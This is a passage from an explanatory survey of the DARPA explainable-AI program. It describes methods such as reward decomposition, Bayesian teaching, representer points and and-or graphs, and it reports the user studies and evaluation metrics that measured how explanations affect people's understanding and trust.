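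If the crash term were only +4, it would no longer exceed the total disadvantage of 5, and the explanation would have to include both crash and position. To show why both are necessary, the method also gives a set of negative reasons. It adds up the positive reasons without the smallest one, here 7 − 3 = 4, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds this sum. Stability alone (3) is too small, so the set is fuel and stability together (5).

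The bars are accurate only if each component bases its prediction on what the whole agent will do. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, trained each component as if the agent would go on to pursue that reward type alone. In a small grid game with gold and treasure, an agent trained this way stood next to the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. The bars showed that it did this because the treasure component predicted that the agent could still take the treasure later, and the gold component predicted that it could still fetch the gold. Stepping onto the treasure would have ended the game before the agent could get the gold. The sum for walking into the wall therefore included both rewards, even though the agent would never collect them.

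Juozapaitis and colleagues fixed this by first finding the action *a*⁺ with the highest total value in the next situation *s*′, and then moving every component towards

*r*_c + γ*Q*_c(*s*′, *a*⁺)

where *r*_c is the reward of type *c* just received and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. They proved that the components converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the grid game the networks came close to the true values.

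The bars also revealed problems in agents that played well. In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a craft must land gently, designers add small "shaping" rewards for things like low speed to help the agent learn. The researchers found that these rewards drove almost every decision, even close to the ground, where they had expected the crash penalty to dominate. In agents trained with the older method, they also found large positive values for reward types that can only be negative, and traced the error to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights.

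Reward decomposition avoids a weakness of heat maps, because the bars show the numbers the agent adds up when it chooses. They do not show how the network arrived at −3 for stability. Users also cannot apply the method to an agent that is already trained, since someone must define the reward types before training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

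### Saliency, reward bars, both or neither

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether heat maps and reward bars help people who know nothing about AI. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw heat maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither.

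The researchers made the heat maps by changing a property of an object, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or lowering its health, and measuring the effect on each reward bar, rather than by blurring. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with any explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy.

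People who saw both reward bars and heat maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, reward bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), while heat maps had a weaker effect that was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

The agent never attacked a friendly object when it had another option, yet it predicted that it would incur heavy penalties for doing so in the future. The researchers called this flaw paranoia. Only eight people noticed it, and all eight had seen reward bars. The flaw came from the training method, SARSA, which estimates the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including its random actions. The agent had sometimes attacked friendly objects at random during training, and its predictions still reflected those attacks after the random actions had stopped. Juozapaitis and colleagues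 had already criticised SARSA for this reason.

The predictions gave no such clear result. Accuracy varied greatly from turn to turn, and no group improved over time. On two turns where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest enemy, no group did better than random guessing. On three other turns, the people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. Some participants complained that they could not combine all the information. At every turn, seeing both explanations added more time than the sum of what heat maps alone and bars alone added. The group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) later reused these predictions to study how to score people's guesses.

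A person can therefore get better at describing an agent without getting better at predicting its actions. This may be partly because the scoring of descriptions gave credit for general statements, such as that the agent maximises its score, which are not enough to predict what it will do on a given turn.

### After-Action Review for AI

The Oregon State team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent partly because the agent had no coherent model of the game. The team therefore built a new agent for a custom StarCraft II game in which two AI players buy troops that fight along two lanes. This agent learned to predict the state of the game 30 seconds ahead and chose its purchases by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. The interface showed part of the tree, so a user could see which futures the agent had considered and check whether its predictions came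 true.

In a study of 22 people, half saw the tree and half saw only the agent's ratings of its immediate options. The first group made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second group made 20. But the researchers noticed that people had to invent their own way of working through the material, so they adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to debrief soldiers after training. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) published the first version for AI, which has seven steps, in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*.

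1. A facilitator explains the game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what should happen. In the Oregon State studies, participants wrote down what they thought the agent should do before they saw it act.
4. The user describes what did happen.
5. The user explains why, with the help of the interface.
6. The user records what the decision taught them.
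7. After the last decision, the user draws general conclusions about the agent.

In early trials, the questions were on index cards. Participants told Dodge, Khanna and colleagues that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then ran a controlled test of the review procedure, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). Participants knew strategy games but not AI, and had to find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning that had arisen naturally in training. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some used the procedure. Those who used it reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others, and a larger share of their reports were real flaws. They were also almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw.

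Asking people questions in a sensible order had a much larger effect than the choice between heat maps and reward bars. The experiment did not include a group that followed the procedure without explanations, so it cannot show how much the tree contributed. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI system is a form of teaching, and that an explanation helps little if the user has no way to work through it.

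### COGLE: choosing between drones

PARC's system, COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), explained the behavior of simulated drones that carried supplies to field units in the mountains. A user had to decide which of two imperfect drones was better for a mission. "What" explanations listed the advantages of a drone's plan in words, "why" explanations gave the reasons for those advantages, and "where" explanations marked risks on a map, such as obstacles the user might have missed.

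In *Explaining autonomous drones*, Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) report that the explanations had "only a small effect" on how well people learned to pick the better drone by themselves. Participants saw the explanations after making each decision, and still could not weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots. The team concluded that it would have been better to show the explanations beforehand, as advice on whether to trust the AI's choice. That would test whether people decide well with help instead of whether they have learned to judge for themselves.

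### CAMEL: causal explanations

Charles River Analytics wanted its system, CAMEL, to answer "what if" questions, such as whether an agent would still have turned west if the enemy had not been there. The team began with an Amidar agent that completed most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. But the explanations made no sense, whatever the team tried. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recount in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* how the team came to suspect the agent instead of the software. When the researchers removed enemies, marked some passages as already visited or moved the player, the agent's score collapsed, even in games that should have been easier. It had memorised what to do in familiar situations. The researchers compared it to an actor following a script, who cannot say what the character would have done in a different scene.

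Their first user study explained this weakness to users. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) showed users how far the agent's value estimates were from the reward it later collected, how closely the current situation resembled its training, and how it would perform in slightly altered games. Among the 18 participants, those who saw the explanations rated the system higher for acceptance than those who did not (4.02 against 2.67 out of 5), a statistically significant difference. They also rated it higher for trust (3.32 against 2.6), but that difference was not significant (p = 0.058), although the abstract states that it was. They were only slightly better at predicting the agent's performance. Because the agent was unreliable, higher trust would not clearly have been a success.

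CAMEL explained agents in StarCraft II. The team described the game's conditions in terms a player would use, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map or the health of a soldier. It changed these conditions, recorded how the agent's actions changed, and fitted a causal model to the results. The system could then query the model to find which conditions would have led to a different action.

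Usually there were many possible answers. In an example the team took from philosophy, some flowers die that would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure counts as an explanation. The researchers found no general way to rank such answers automatically. The causal model is also separate from the agent's network, so it is open to Rudin's objection that an approximate model must be wrong somewhere.

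In the final study, participants with some experience of StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers had designed the AI to fail in about a third of the attacks, following hidden rules. For example, it failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Participants understood the AI better and scored higher after studying CAMEL's explanations, but the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. Participants learned when to use the AI, and some positioned their own soldiers to lure enemies out of the quarter where it would fail.

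Unlike most of the program's user studies, this study measured whether people used an AI system better. But the hidden rules were short and used the kinds of conditions that the causal model could express. The first Amidar agent's flaws, by contrast, came from training, and CAMEL's approach had found no sensible explanation for them.

The participants' own theories were hard to change. Some said the AI was "scared of the big enemies", and others credited it with elaborate tactics when it was only attacking whatever was nearest. A few understood a correct explanation but still rejected it because no human player would fail that way. The researchers had the most success when they showed participants contrasting examples of good and bad play and had them read each explanation aloud and think about what it meant.

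## Explaining through training examples, simpler models and the user's beliefs, 2017–2022

Some participants in CAMEL's final study rejected a correct explanation because no human player would fail the way the AI did. The Rutgers team studied this tendency to judge an AI by comparing it with oneself, and used a simulated learner to choose its explanations. UCLA built a system that updates its estimate of the user's beliefs during a conversation. Carnegie Mellon traced a network's predictions to its training data without modeling the user, while UT Dallas and Texas A&M used models simple enough for people to read.

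### Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching treats a computer model as a pupil and picks examples that will lead it to the AI's conclusion, even if the AI was wrong. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) used this method to explain the image classifier ResNet-50.

Suppose the AI has put an image *d* in category A, and the user is wondering whether it chose A or B. The teacher considers many sets of training images, each made up of a pair *a* from category A and a pair *b* from category B. For each set, it calculates the probability that a learner who had seen only those four images would also choose A:

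*F*(*a*, *b*) = p(*d* | *a*) / [p(*d* | *a*) + p(*d* | *b*)]

Here p(*d* | *a*) measures how well the image fits a category that the learner knows only from the examples *a*. The teacher then chooses a set with a probability proportional to *F*:

P(*a*, *b*) = *F*(*a*, *b*) / Σ *F*(*a*′, *b*′)

The sum runs over all the candidate sets.

In a small example, the AI has labelled a photograph of a barn with a weathervane "flagpole", and the teacher can show only one flagpole and one barn. The first candidate set has a thin pole against the sky and a wide barn with a bare roof. If the photograph's fit is 0.08 to the pole and 0.02 to the barn, *F* is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. The second set has a large flag and a barn much like the one in the photograph. If the fit is 0.02 to the flag and 0.03 to the barn, *F* is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.03) = 0.4. If these are the only candidates, the teacher shows the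 first set with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds, and the second with probability one-third.

The real choice was among roughly 10¹¹ sets of four images per trial, so the researchers searched a random sample of about a million.

The simulated learner was ResNet-50 with a probabilistic last layer, not a detailed model of a person, and it shared its parameters with the AI whose labels it was meant to explain. Yang and colleagues argue that this choice is justified because the network predicts human labels well. When they compared the two, the categories that were hard for participants were also hard for the network, as long as the AI was right. The match was poor when the AI misclassified an image from a category it usually got right, a case where a user especially needs an explanation.

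The same reasoning works for parts of an image. If the teacher chooses which pixels to show instead of which photographs, the average of its choices is a saliency map. The formula is the same as in RISE, Boston University's method from the same program, except that it samples the random masks differently.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge an agreement with DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory but do not name the XAI program. Gunning and Aha, however, list Bayesian teaching as the Rutgers team's approach.

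### Expecting the AI to agree with you

The user study had 631 crowd workers. Each saw 150 images and guessed which of two labels "a robot" had given each one, without learning whether the guess was right. The researchers chose 100 images that the AI had got wrong and 50 that it had got right. Some people saw only the image and the two labels, while others also saw examples, saliency maps or both.

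| Who is predicting the AI's label | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who knows the true label and assumes the AI does too | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 76 people without explanations | 85.26% | 32.54% | 49.83% |
| 66 people with chosen examples and maps | 78.90% | 43.98% | 55.04% |

Without explanations, people mostly predicted that the AI would give the label they would have given themselves, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. It was strongest for familiar categories, where people were better at predicting the AI's correct labels but worse at predicting its mistakes.

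The overall gain of about five points depends on the unusual mix of images. Explanations improved predictions by 11.4 points when the AI was wrong and worsened them by 6.4 points when it was right. At those rates, explanations help overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 36% of the time, and few people would use a classifier that fails so often. Explanations could still be useful to someone who mainly wants to catch errors.

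Most of this effect seems to have come from the saliency maps. Across all conditions, they helped people predict the AI's mistakes and made them worse at predicting its correct labels. SRI's first error maps had the same effect, which suggests that the maps made people more suspicious in general. Adding examples made no significant difference on average. Examples that the teacher had selected as helpful worked better than random ones when the AI was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong (p = 0.08). The distinctive part of the method, choosing whole images for a simulated learner, therefore mainly helped people confirm correct labels.

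In a separate test, 74 people judged which of two pairs of examples had influenced the AI more. They picked the teacher's pair over a random pair 53% of the time and over a deliberately misleading pair 64% of the time.

### Representer points

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents a method from Carnegie Mellon for finding which training examples were responsible for a prediction. The method expresses a network's score for a class as a sum with one term for each training example.

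The last layer of a classifier multiplies a list of features *f*, which the earlier layers computed from the image, by a matrix of weights Θ. The score before conversion to a probability is Φ = Θ*f*. Suppose the network was trained to minimise its average loss *L* over *n* examples plus a penalty λ‖Θ‖², which discourages large weights in the last layer. When training has fully settled, small changes to Θ no longer reduce this total, so its gradient is zero:

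(1/*n*) Σᵢ ∂*Lᵢ*/∂Θ + 2λΘ = 0

Solving for Θ shows that the weights are themselves a sum over the training examples. Substituting that sum into Φ = Θ*f* gives the score of a new image *t*:

Φₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ(*fᵢ* · *fₜ*), where αᵢ = −(1/2λ*n*) ∂*Lᵢ*/∂Φᵢ

Each term is a weight αᵢ multiplied by the similarity between the features of a training image and those of the new one. With the usual classification loss, αᵢ is the correct value for the class (1 or 0) minus the probability the network gives that class, all divided by 2λ*n*. A training image that the network classifies confidently and correctly therefore has little weight.

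For example, suppose 2λ*n* is 1 and the class is "antelope". One training image is labelled "antelope" and the network gives that class a probability of 0.7, so its α is 0.3. Another is labelled "zebra", but the network gives "antelope" a probability of 0.2, so its α is −0.2. If their similarities to a new image are 10 and 20, they contribute +3 and −4 to that image's antelope score. Yeh and colleagues call the first kind of example excitatory and the second inhibitory.

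The decomposition is exact only if λ is greater than zero and the gradient is very close to zero. Without the penalty, the term 2λΘ disappears and the equation no longer determines the weights. Ordinary training rarely brings the gradient that close to zero, so the researchers finish training the last layer with a more precise optimiser.

Many existing networks meet neither condition. The researchers refit the last layer of these networks, with the penalty, to reproduce the original outputs. Refitting took less than a minute for a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the old ones. The resulting explanation strictly applies to the refitted network rather than the original.

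### The contrast with influence functions

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang had made practical for such models in 2017, answer a different question. They estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training example were missing, without actually retraining the network. For a test image *t* and a training example *i*, the estimate is

(1/*n*) ∇*Lₜ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*Lᵢ*

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives. A positive value means that removing the example would make the loss worse.

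Removing a training example with a large representer value may not change the prediction, because other, similar images might take its place when the network is retrained. The decomposition also treats the features as fixed, although the earlier layers learned them from the same training data. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language processing, counts this as a disadvantage compared with influence functions, which can be applied to the whole model.

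Representer values are much faster to compute than influence values. On CIFAR-10, influence values for one test image took an average of 267 seconds, while representer values took 0.1 seconds after about 7 seconds of one-time preparation. For more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, every training image had an influence of exactly zero, so the influence values couldn't show which training images mattered. This can happen because influence depends on the slope of the loss, which is close to zero where the network is very confident.

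To compare how well the two methods find bad data, the researchers mislabeled 40% of a set of car and horse pictures, then simulated a person checking the pictures in the order each method ranked them. Both methods uncovered about the same number of wrong labels, but correcting those found through representer values led to higher test accuracy.

In one case, a network that classified animals misclassified 15 of 181 antelope pictures, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples. These four images showed antelopes but were labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that these labels had taught the network to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears beside something larger. This plausibly explains the low antelope score, but not why the network chose deer. The researchers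 suggested cleaning up the labels but did not report retraining the network to see whether the errors went away.

The DARPA program very probably paid for this work. The paper acknowledges DARPA under an Air Force contract number, again without naming the program, but the number is only six higher than the Rutgers agreement's in the same series, and Gunning and Aha credit the Carnegie Mellon team with improving on influence functions. They describe the work's purpose as finding the training data behind an agent's policy, whereas most of the paper's experiments are on image classification. Researchers have since studied which training data lie behind the behavior of language models.

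### Models that can answer questions exactly

The UT Dallas team used tractable probabilistic models, which describe how probable different combinations of facts are and restrict how the facts can depend on one another. A model of cooking videos might have 30 yes-or-no variables, such as whether a knife is visible and whether someone is cutting, which gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. To find the probability of cutting given a knife, a program may have to add up the probabilities of hundreds of millions of them. Without restrictions on how the variables depend on one another, there may be no shortcut, so programs often approximate the answer.

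One of the models in XAITK's catalogue, the cutset network, avoids this problem by combining a decision tree with simple networks of probabilities. The decision tree splits the cases on a few variables. Each branch ends in a tree-shaped network, in which each remaining variable depends directly on at most one other. A program can start at an outermost variable, sum the probabilities over its possible values, pass the result to the variable it depends on, and repeat. A network of 30 two-valued variables has 29 links, with four combinations of values per link, so the program needs about 116 small products instead of a billion.

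This allows exact answers to two kinds of question. A posterior marginal is the probability of one fact given what the system has observed, such as the probability that someone is cutting given that there is a knife. The most probable explanation is the most likely combination of all the unobserved facts, given those observations.

Limiting each variable to one direct dependency makes the model less flexible. If cutting depends on a particular combination of knife, carrot and hand position, the network cannot represent this, so the decision tree above it needs more splits. Each split makes the model longer to read and leaves less training data for each branch.

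According to Gunning and Aha, the UT Dallas team combined its models with neural networks to make learning faster and more accurate, and let users correct the model or add background knowledge. The system's answers are exact only with respect to its model. In the cooking example, another program first has to recognise the knife in the video. If that program mistakes a spoon for a knife, the system will calculate the probability of cutting exactly, but from a false observation.

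### Mimic learning and the detection of false news

Texas A&M kept the deep network for making predictions and added a shallow model to explain them. In mimic learning, the shallow model, such as a small decision tree, learns to reproduce the deep network's outputs for many inputs. These outputs hold more information than the original labels. Two news stories may both have the label "false", but if the deep network gives them 95% and 55% probabilities of being false, the shallow model can learn that the second is less clearly false.

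Rudin's objection to approximate models applies here because the user reads an explanation drawn from the shallow model for a decision the deep network made. A developer can at least measure how often the two models' outputs differ.

The team applied its system to data from Twitter, Facebook and news websites. For news, the interface used heat maps and topic clusters to show which features had led to a prediction. Gunning and Aha report that detection remained competitive, but give no figures. XAITK also lists research on how assistants that explain their output in news-review platforms affect the spread of misinformation. Such explanations can show a reader which wording or topics the detector associates with false stories, but not whether a particular claim is false. A reader who trusts the highlighted words may therefore reject a true story written in a suspicious style.

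### And-or graphs and a model of the user's mind

UCLA's image systems represented a scene as an and-or graph, a kind of grammar for things that have parts. An AND node divides something into its parts, such as a body into a head, a torso and limbs. An OR node lists alternatives, such as different poses. To interpret a photograph, the program selects one alternative at each OR node and matches the parts to places in the image. The result is a parse graph, from which a person can read what the program identified and where.

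*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses these graphs to explain how it recognises people's poses and actions. The system can find a leg directly from the pixels, from smaller parts it has already found, or from the leg's position in a larger part such as the lower body. The last method works even when the leg is hard to see.

"ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else believes. The system uses three parse graphs, which represent its own interpretation of the image, its estimate of what the user has understood of the image, and the user's idea of what the system can detect.

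The system uses the first two in a game where the user sees a blurred photograph and has to decide, for instance, whether the person in it is running or walking. The system has the sharp version. When the user asks where the left arm is, the system answers with a "bubble", a circle in which the picture becomes clearer. It then updates its estimate of what the user knows and uses that estimate to choose the next bubble. Akula and colleagues trained the system by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct and confident answers and for user satisfaction, and a penalty for using many bubbles.

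Over 500 test games, users solved 81.3% of the tasks with an average of 10.5 bubbles. With a version that did not estimate the user's knowledge, users solved 77.1% and needed 28 bubbles. When three graduate students chose the bubbles instead, users solved 78.9% with six.

For the third graph, users saw new, sharp photographs and predicted which parts the system would detect. Akula and colleagues define justified positive trust as the share of the system's successes that the user expected, and justified negative trust as the same share for its failures. These measures are essentially the two middle columns of the Rutgers study's table. They are stricter than a trust rating, because a user who trusts everything scores zero on justified negative trust.

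In a study with 120 students, those who used X-ToM scored significantly higher on both measures than those who saw saliency maps or only the system's answers (p < 0.01). Saliency maps were no better than answers alone. But the questions were about the three ways of finding a body part, which X-ToM's bubbles illustrated and saliency maps could not show. Also, no group used the dialogue without the model of the user's mind, so the study cannot show that this model improved trust. *CX-ToM* (2021), a later version with counterfactual explanations, reports a trust study with the same number of participants and the same two comparison groups.

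### A robot that opens medicine bottles

UCLA also used and-or graphs to plan a robot's actions over time. In *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds, Gao and colleagues taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. DARPA funded the study, according to UCLA Samueli's *In Robots We Trust?* (2019). The task is hard to learn from video because video doesn't record the force of the crucial push or squeeze. People therefore wore a glove with force sensors while giving 64 demonstrations with three bottles: one without a lock, one with a push-and-twist cap and one with a pinch-and-twist cap.

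The robot learned two models from these demonstrations. A symbolic planner used an and-or graph to represent which sequences of actions open a bottle. The haptic model was a neural network that predicted the next action from the forces at the gripper. Since a gripper has fewer fingers than a hand, the researchers trained the network to translate the gripper's readings into what a human hand would have felt.

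A parser combined the two. As a simplified example, suppose the haptic model gives "twist" a probability of 0.6 and "push" 0.4, but the planner gives them 0.1 and 0.9 because the robot has only just grasped the cap. Multiplying the probabilities for each action gives 0.06 for twisting and 0.36 for pushing, so the robot pushes.

The robot tried to open the three bottles and two new ones 31 times each. It performed much better with both models than with either alone, and also succeeded with the new bottles.

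The researchers then showed people videos of the robot with different explanations. The symbolic explanation showed the robot's plan as a sequence of actions, the haptic one showed the forces, and a text summary described the key actions, including how often the robot had pushed and twisted the cap. Participants rated how much they trusted the robot, then watched new attempts without explanations and predicted what the robot would do.

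Detailed, real-time displays of the robot's decisions produced more trust than the text summary. But the summary contained much less information, so this result does not prove that pictures work better than words. Edmonds and colleagues also found that the parts of the system that contributed most to its success did not necessarily produce the explanations that built the most trust. A designer who chose explanations by trust ratings alone could therefore end up showing users the parts that contributed less.

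### Scouts that infer a commander's priorities

In X-ToM, the user's replies changed what the system explained but not what it did. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), published a year after the program ended, describes a game in which the user's replies also changed what the system did. Song-Chun Zhu, who had led the UCLA team, was the senior author and Edmonds was a co-author, so the work follows directly from the earlier projects.

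A human commander directs three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 × 20 tiles. The scouts must find a safe path while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Only the commander knows the weight of each goal, given as percentages that add up to 100. The researchers prepared seven sets of weights. Four had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one valued everything except resources.

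In each round, every scout proposes a move and explains it, and the commander can only accept or reject each proposal. The scouts then update their estimate of the commander's priorities and act on it without asking again. Games averaged 18 rounds of feedback.

The scouts infer the commander's priorities from a reply in two ways. If the commander accepts a direct route and rejects a detour to collect gold, time probably matters more than resources. The scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of acceptance and rejection, and the scouts favour priorities for which the chosen combination would have been the most instructive reply.

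According to *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an article from BIGAI, a Beijing institute where several of the researchers worked, the scouts' estimate matched the commander's priorities as early as 25% of the way into the game. By about halfway through, users could tell what the scouts were prioritising. The scouts learned quickly in part because they already knew the four goals and had to work out only their relative weights. A robot outside the game would also have to discover which goals a person has.

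Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three types of explanation. Some types helped people work better with the scouts but didn't necessarily help them judge how well the scouts had inferred their priorities.

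## Testing explanations on people, 2018–2026

The program's twelfth team, led by IHMC, had to work out how explanations affect the people who use them and how to measure those effects.

### A chain from explanation to performance

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes explanation as a series of causes and effects. Instructions give a new user a rough mental model of the system, and experience, including the system's explanations, refines it. A better mental model leads to better performance, and to trust in the system where it is reliable and mistrust where it isn't.

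A user who learns that a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them should expect mistakes on cars in a showroom, check those answers and rely on the others. But any step between receiving an explanation and using it well can fail. A user may like an explanation without learning from it, or learn something true that doesn't help with the task. Hoffman and colleagues therefore treated each step as a hypothesis for the other teams' experiments to test.

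They also argued that whether a statement explains anything depends on what the user already knows and wants to do. Someone who asks why the system made a decision needs a different answer from someone who asks what to do when it fails.

DARPA originally wanted a computational model of this process, which the team would check against the other eleven teams' results. The managers later concluded that this was too ambitious, and the team delivered descriptive models, which name the steps without calculating an outcome. The team's view of explanation suggests that the original plan was so hard because, to predict an explanation's effect, a program would have to represent the user's knowledge and goals as well as the explanation. The data for checking the model would also have come from experiments with very different tasks.

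### What to measure

Hoffman and colleagues proposed separate measures for the different parts of the process.

| Measure | What it captures | How researchers collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Properties such as clarity and completeness | Independent experts answer seven yes-or-no items |
| Explanation satisfaction | How far users feel that they understand the system | Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5 |
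| Curiosity | Why a user wants an explanation | Users tick any of six reasons, such as surprise at what the AI did |
| Mental model | What the user believes about how the system works | Users predict its output, describe it or draw a diagram of it |
| Trust and reliance | Whether users trust the system and would act on its output | Users rate the system several times during a study |
| Performance | How well the person and the system do the task together | Researchers record success, speed and errors |

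The Explanation Goodness Checklist and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale cover nearly the same qualities of an explanation. One checklist item is "The explanation lets me know how trustworthy the tool is", and on the scale, users rate whether the explanation lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to. Both also have items on whether the explanation is detailed enough and whether it seems complete. However, researchers who did not build the system complete the checklist by looking at the explanation alone, while study participants complete the scale after working with the system.

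The early evidence for the satisfaction scale was thin. At a meeting of program researchers, 35 people judged how essential each draft item was. On an index from −1 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, although the team cited 0.50 as the minimum. The team dropped an item about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing.

Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad accounts of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good accounts scored higher on average (42.75 against 30.00), but the difference was not statistically significant. The printed statistics also contain errors. An F value of 0.455 does not match the stated p < 0.08, though 4.55 would, and the average of 42.75 is impossible because eight items with a maximum of 5 can total only 40. The researchers had made the bad accounts sparse, with irrelevant details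 and some false statements. The test therefore provides little evidence of how people would rate a fluent, detailed explanation that is false, which DARPA's call had not ruled out.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to understanding, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems. Hoffman and colleagues recommended asking users to describe how they think a system works and comparing their account with an expert's. Researchers can break both accounts into single claims and count how many they share. The team's example of an expert account of cruise control contains six claims, including that a magnet sits on the drive shaft. A user who gives three of them would score 50% for completeness. False claims don't lower this score, so the team also wanted researchers to check whether the user's claims were correct.

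The team advised testing people's mental models in more than one way, because people can do well on one test and badly on another. It cited a 1980s experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even wrong understanding of it.

The team also wanted trust to be rated repeatedly, because a single mistake that no human would make can turn justified trust into suspicion of everything the system does. Its recommended items cover how confident the user is and how predictable, reliable and efficient the system seems. They measure how much the user trusts the system, so a high score doesn't show whether that trust is appropriate.

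None of the measures came with a passing score. Hoffman and colleagues pointed out that what counts as good performance depends on the task: a surgeon who succeeds in 90% of spinal operations would seem exceptional, while a carpal tunnel surgeon with a slightly lower success rate might be considered inadequate.

### The Naval Research Laboratory's evaluation

The Naval Research Laboratory based its evaluation on IHMC's model. Gunning and Aha list four conditions under which people would do a task in the first phase.

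- **With explanation:** the system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- **Without explanation:** people use the same system but see no explanations.
- **Partial explanation:** the system leaves out some parts of its explanations.
- **Control:** people use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, because the system's recommendations stay the same. Testing partial explanations can show which part of a display is useful. Comparing the system with a control condition, an ordinary deep network, tests the system as a whole. If making a model explainable had reduced its accuracy, people might do better with its explanations than without them, but still worse than with an ordinary deep network. Several of the teams' published studies, including SRI's and Rutgers's, compared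 different explanations of one system and so could not detect such a loss.

The program's managers dropped the common test problems planned for the second phase because they thought they would learn more from a wider range.

In the program's final year, the laboratory's evaluation team, under Eric Vorm, graded the user studies instead. Its Explanation Scoring System scored parts of a study's design, including the task, the explanations and interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and the methods for collecting and analysing data. The scores measured how well a study could test an explanation, not how well the explanation worked, so a careful study could in principle score well even if it found no benefit.

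About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies, according to Turek's July 2021 slides on the National Academies website. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, did the experiments on their own, often on crowdsourcing sites.

The total shows that DARPA made its teams test explanations on people, which was unusual at the time, but it does not show how well the explanations worked. The results cannot sensibly be averaged into a single effect because participants did different tasks. Rutgers's participants guessed an image classifier's labels, CAMEL's defended a base, and many of Oregon State's described how an agent made decisions. Large online studies, such as Rutgers's with 631 crowd workers, also count most toward the total.

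The slides also list general lessons. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but this does not mean that they made better decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which fits the visual question answering studies, although some displays in those studies also made people less accurate when the AI was right.

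### When explanations belong to the wrong question

UT Dallas tested its cooking-video system with researchers at the University of Florida. A deep network labelled the actions, objects and places in each frame, and a cutset network corrected the labels and answered questions, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. To explain its answers, the system marked the relevant stretches of video. For each stretch, it gave scores for the detected action, object and place, and listed the three most likely combinations.

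Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, recruited 160 crowd workers to answer 20 yes-or-no questions each about the videos. The researchers chose the questions so that the system answered 16 of the 20 correctly. One group received only the system's answers. A second group also received the system's real explanations, and a third received the answers with explanations taken from other questions. A fourth group worked without the system's answers. The table compares the other groups with the answers-only group.

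| What people saw | Errors | Time per question | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and real explanations | Fewer | Shorter | Higher |
| Answers and mismatched explanations | More | Shorter | Lower |
| Videos only | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not applicable |

The real explanations gave people a significant advantage over watching the videos unaided, while the system's answers alone did not. The explanations may have helped by showing people where in a video to look.

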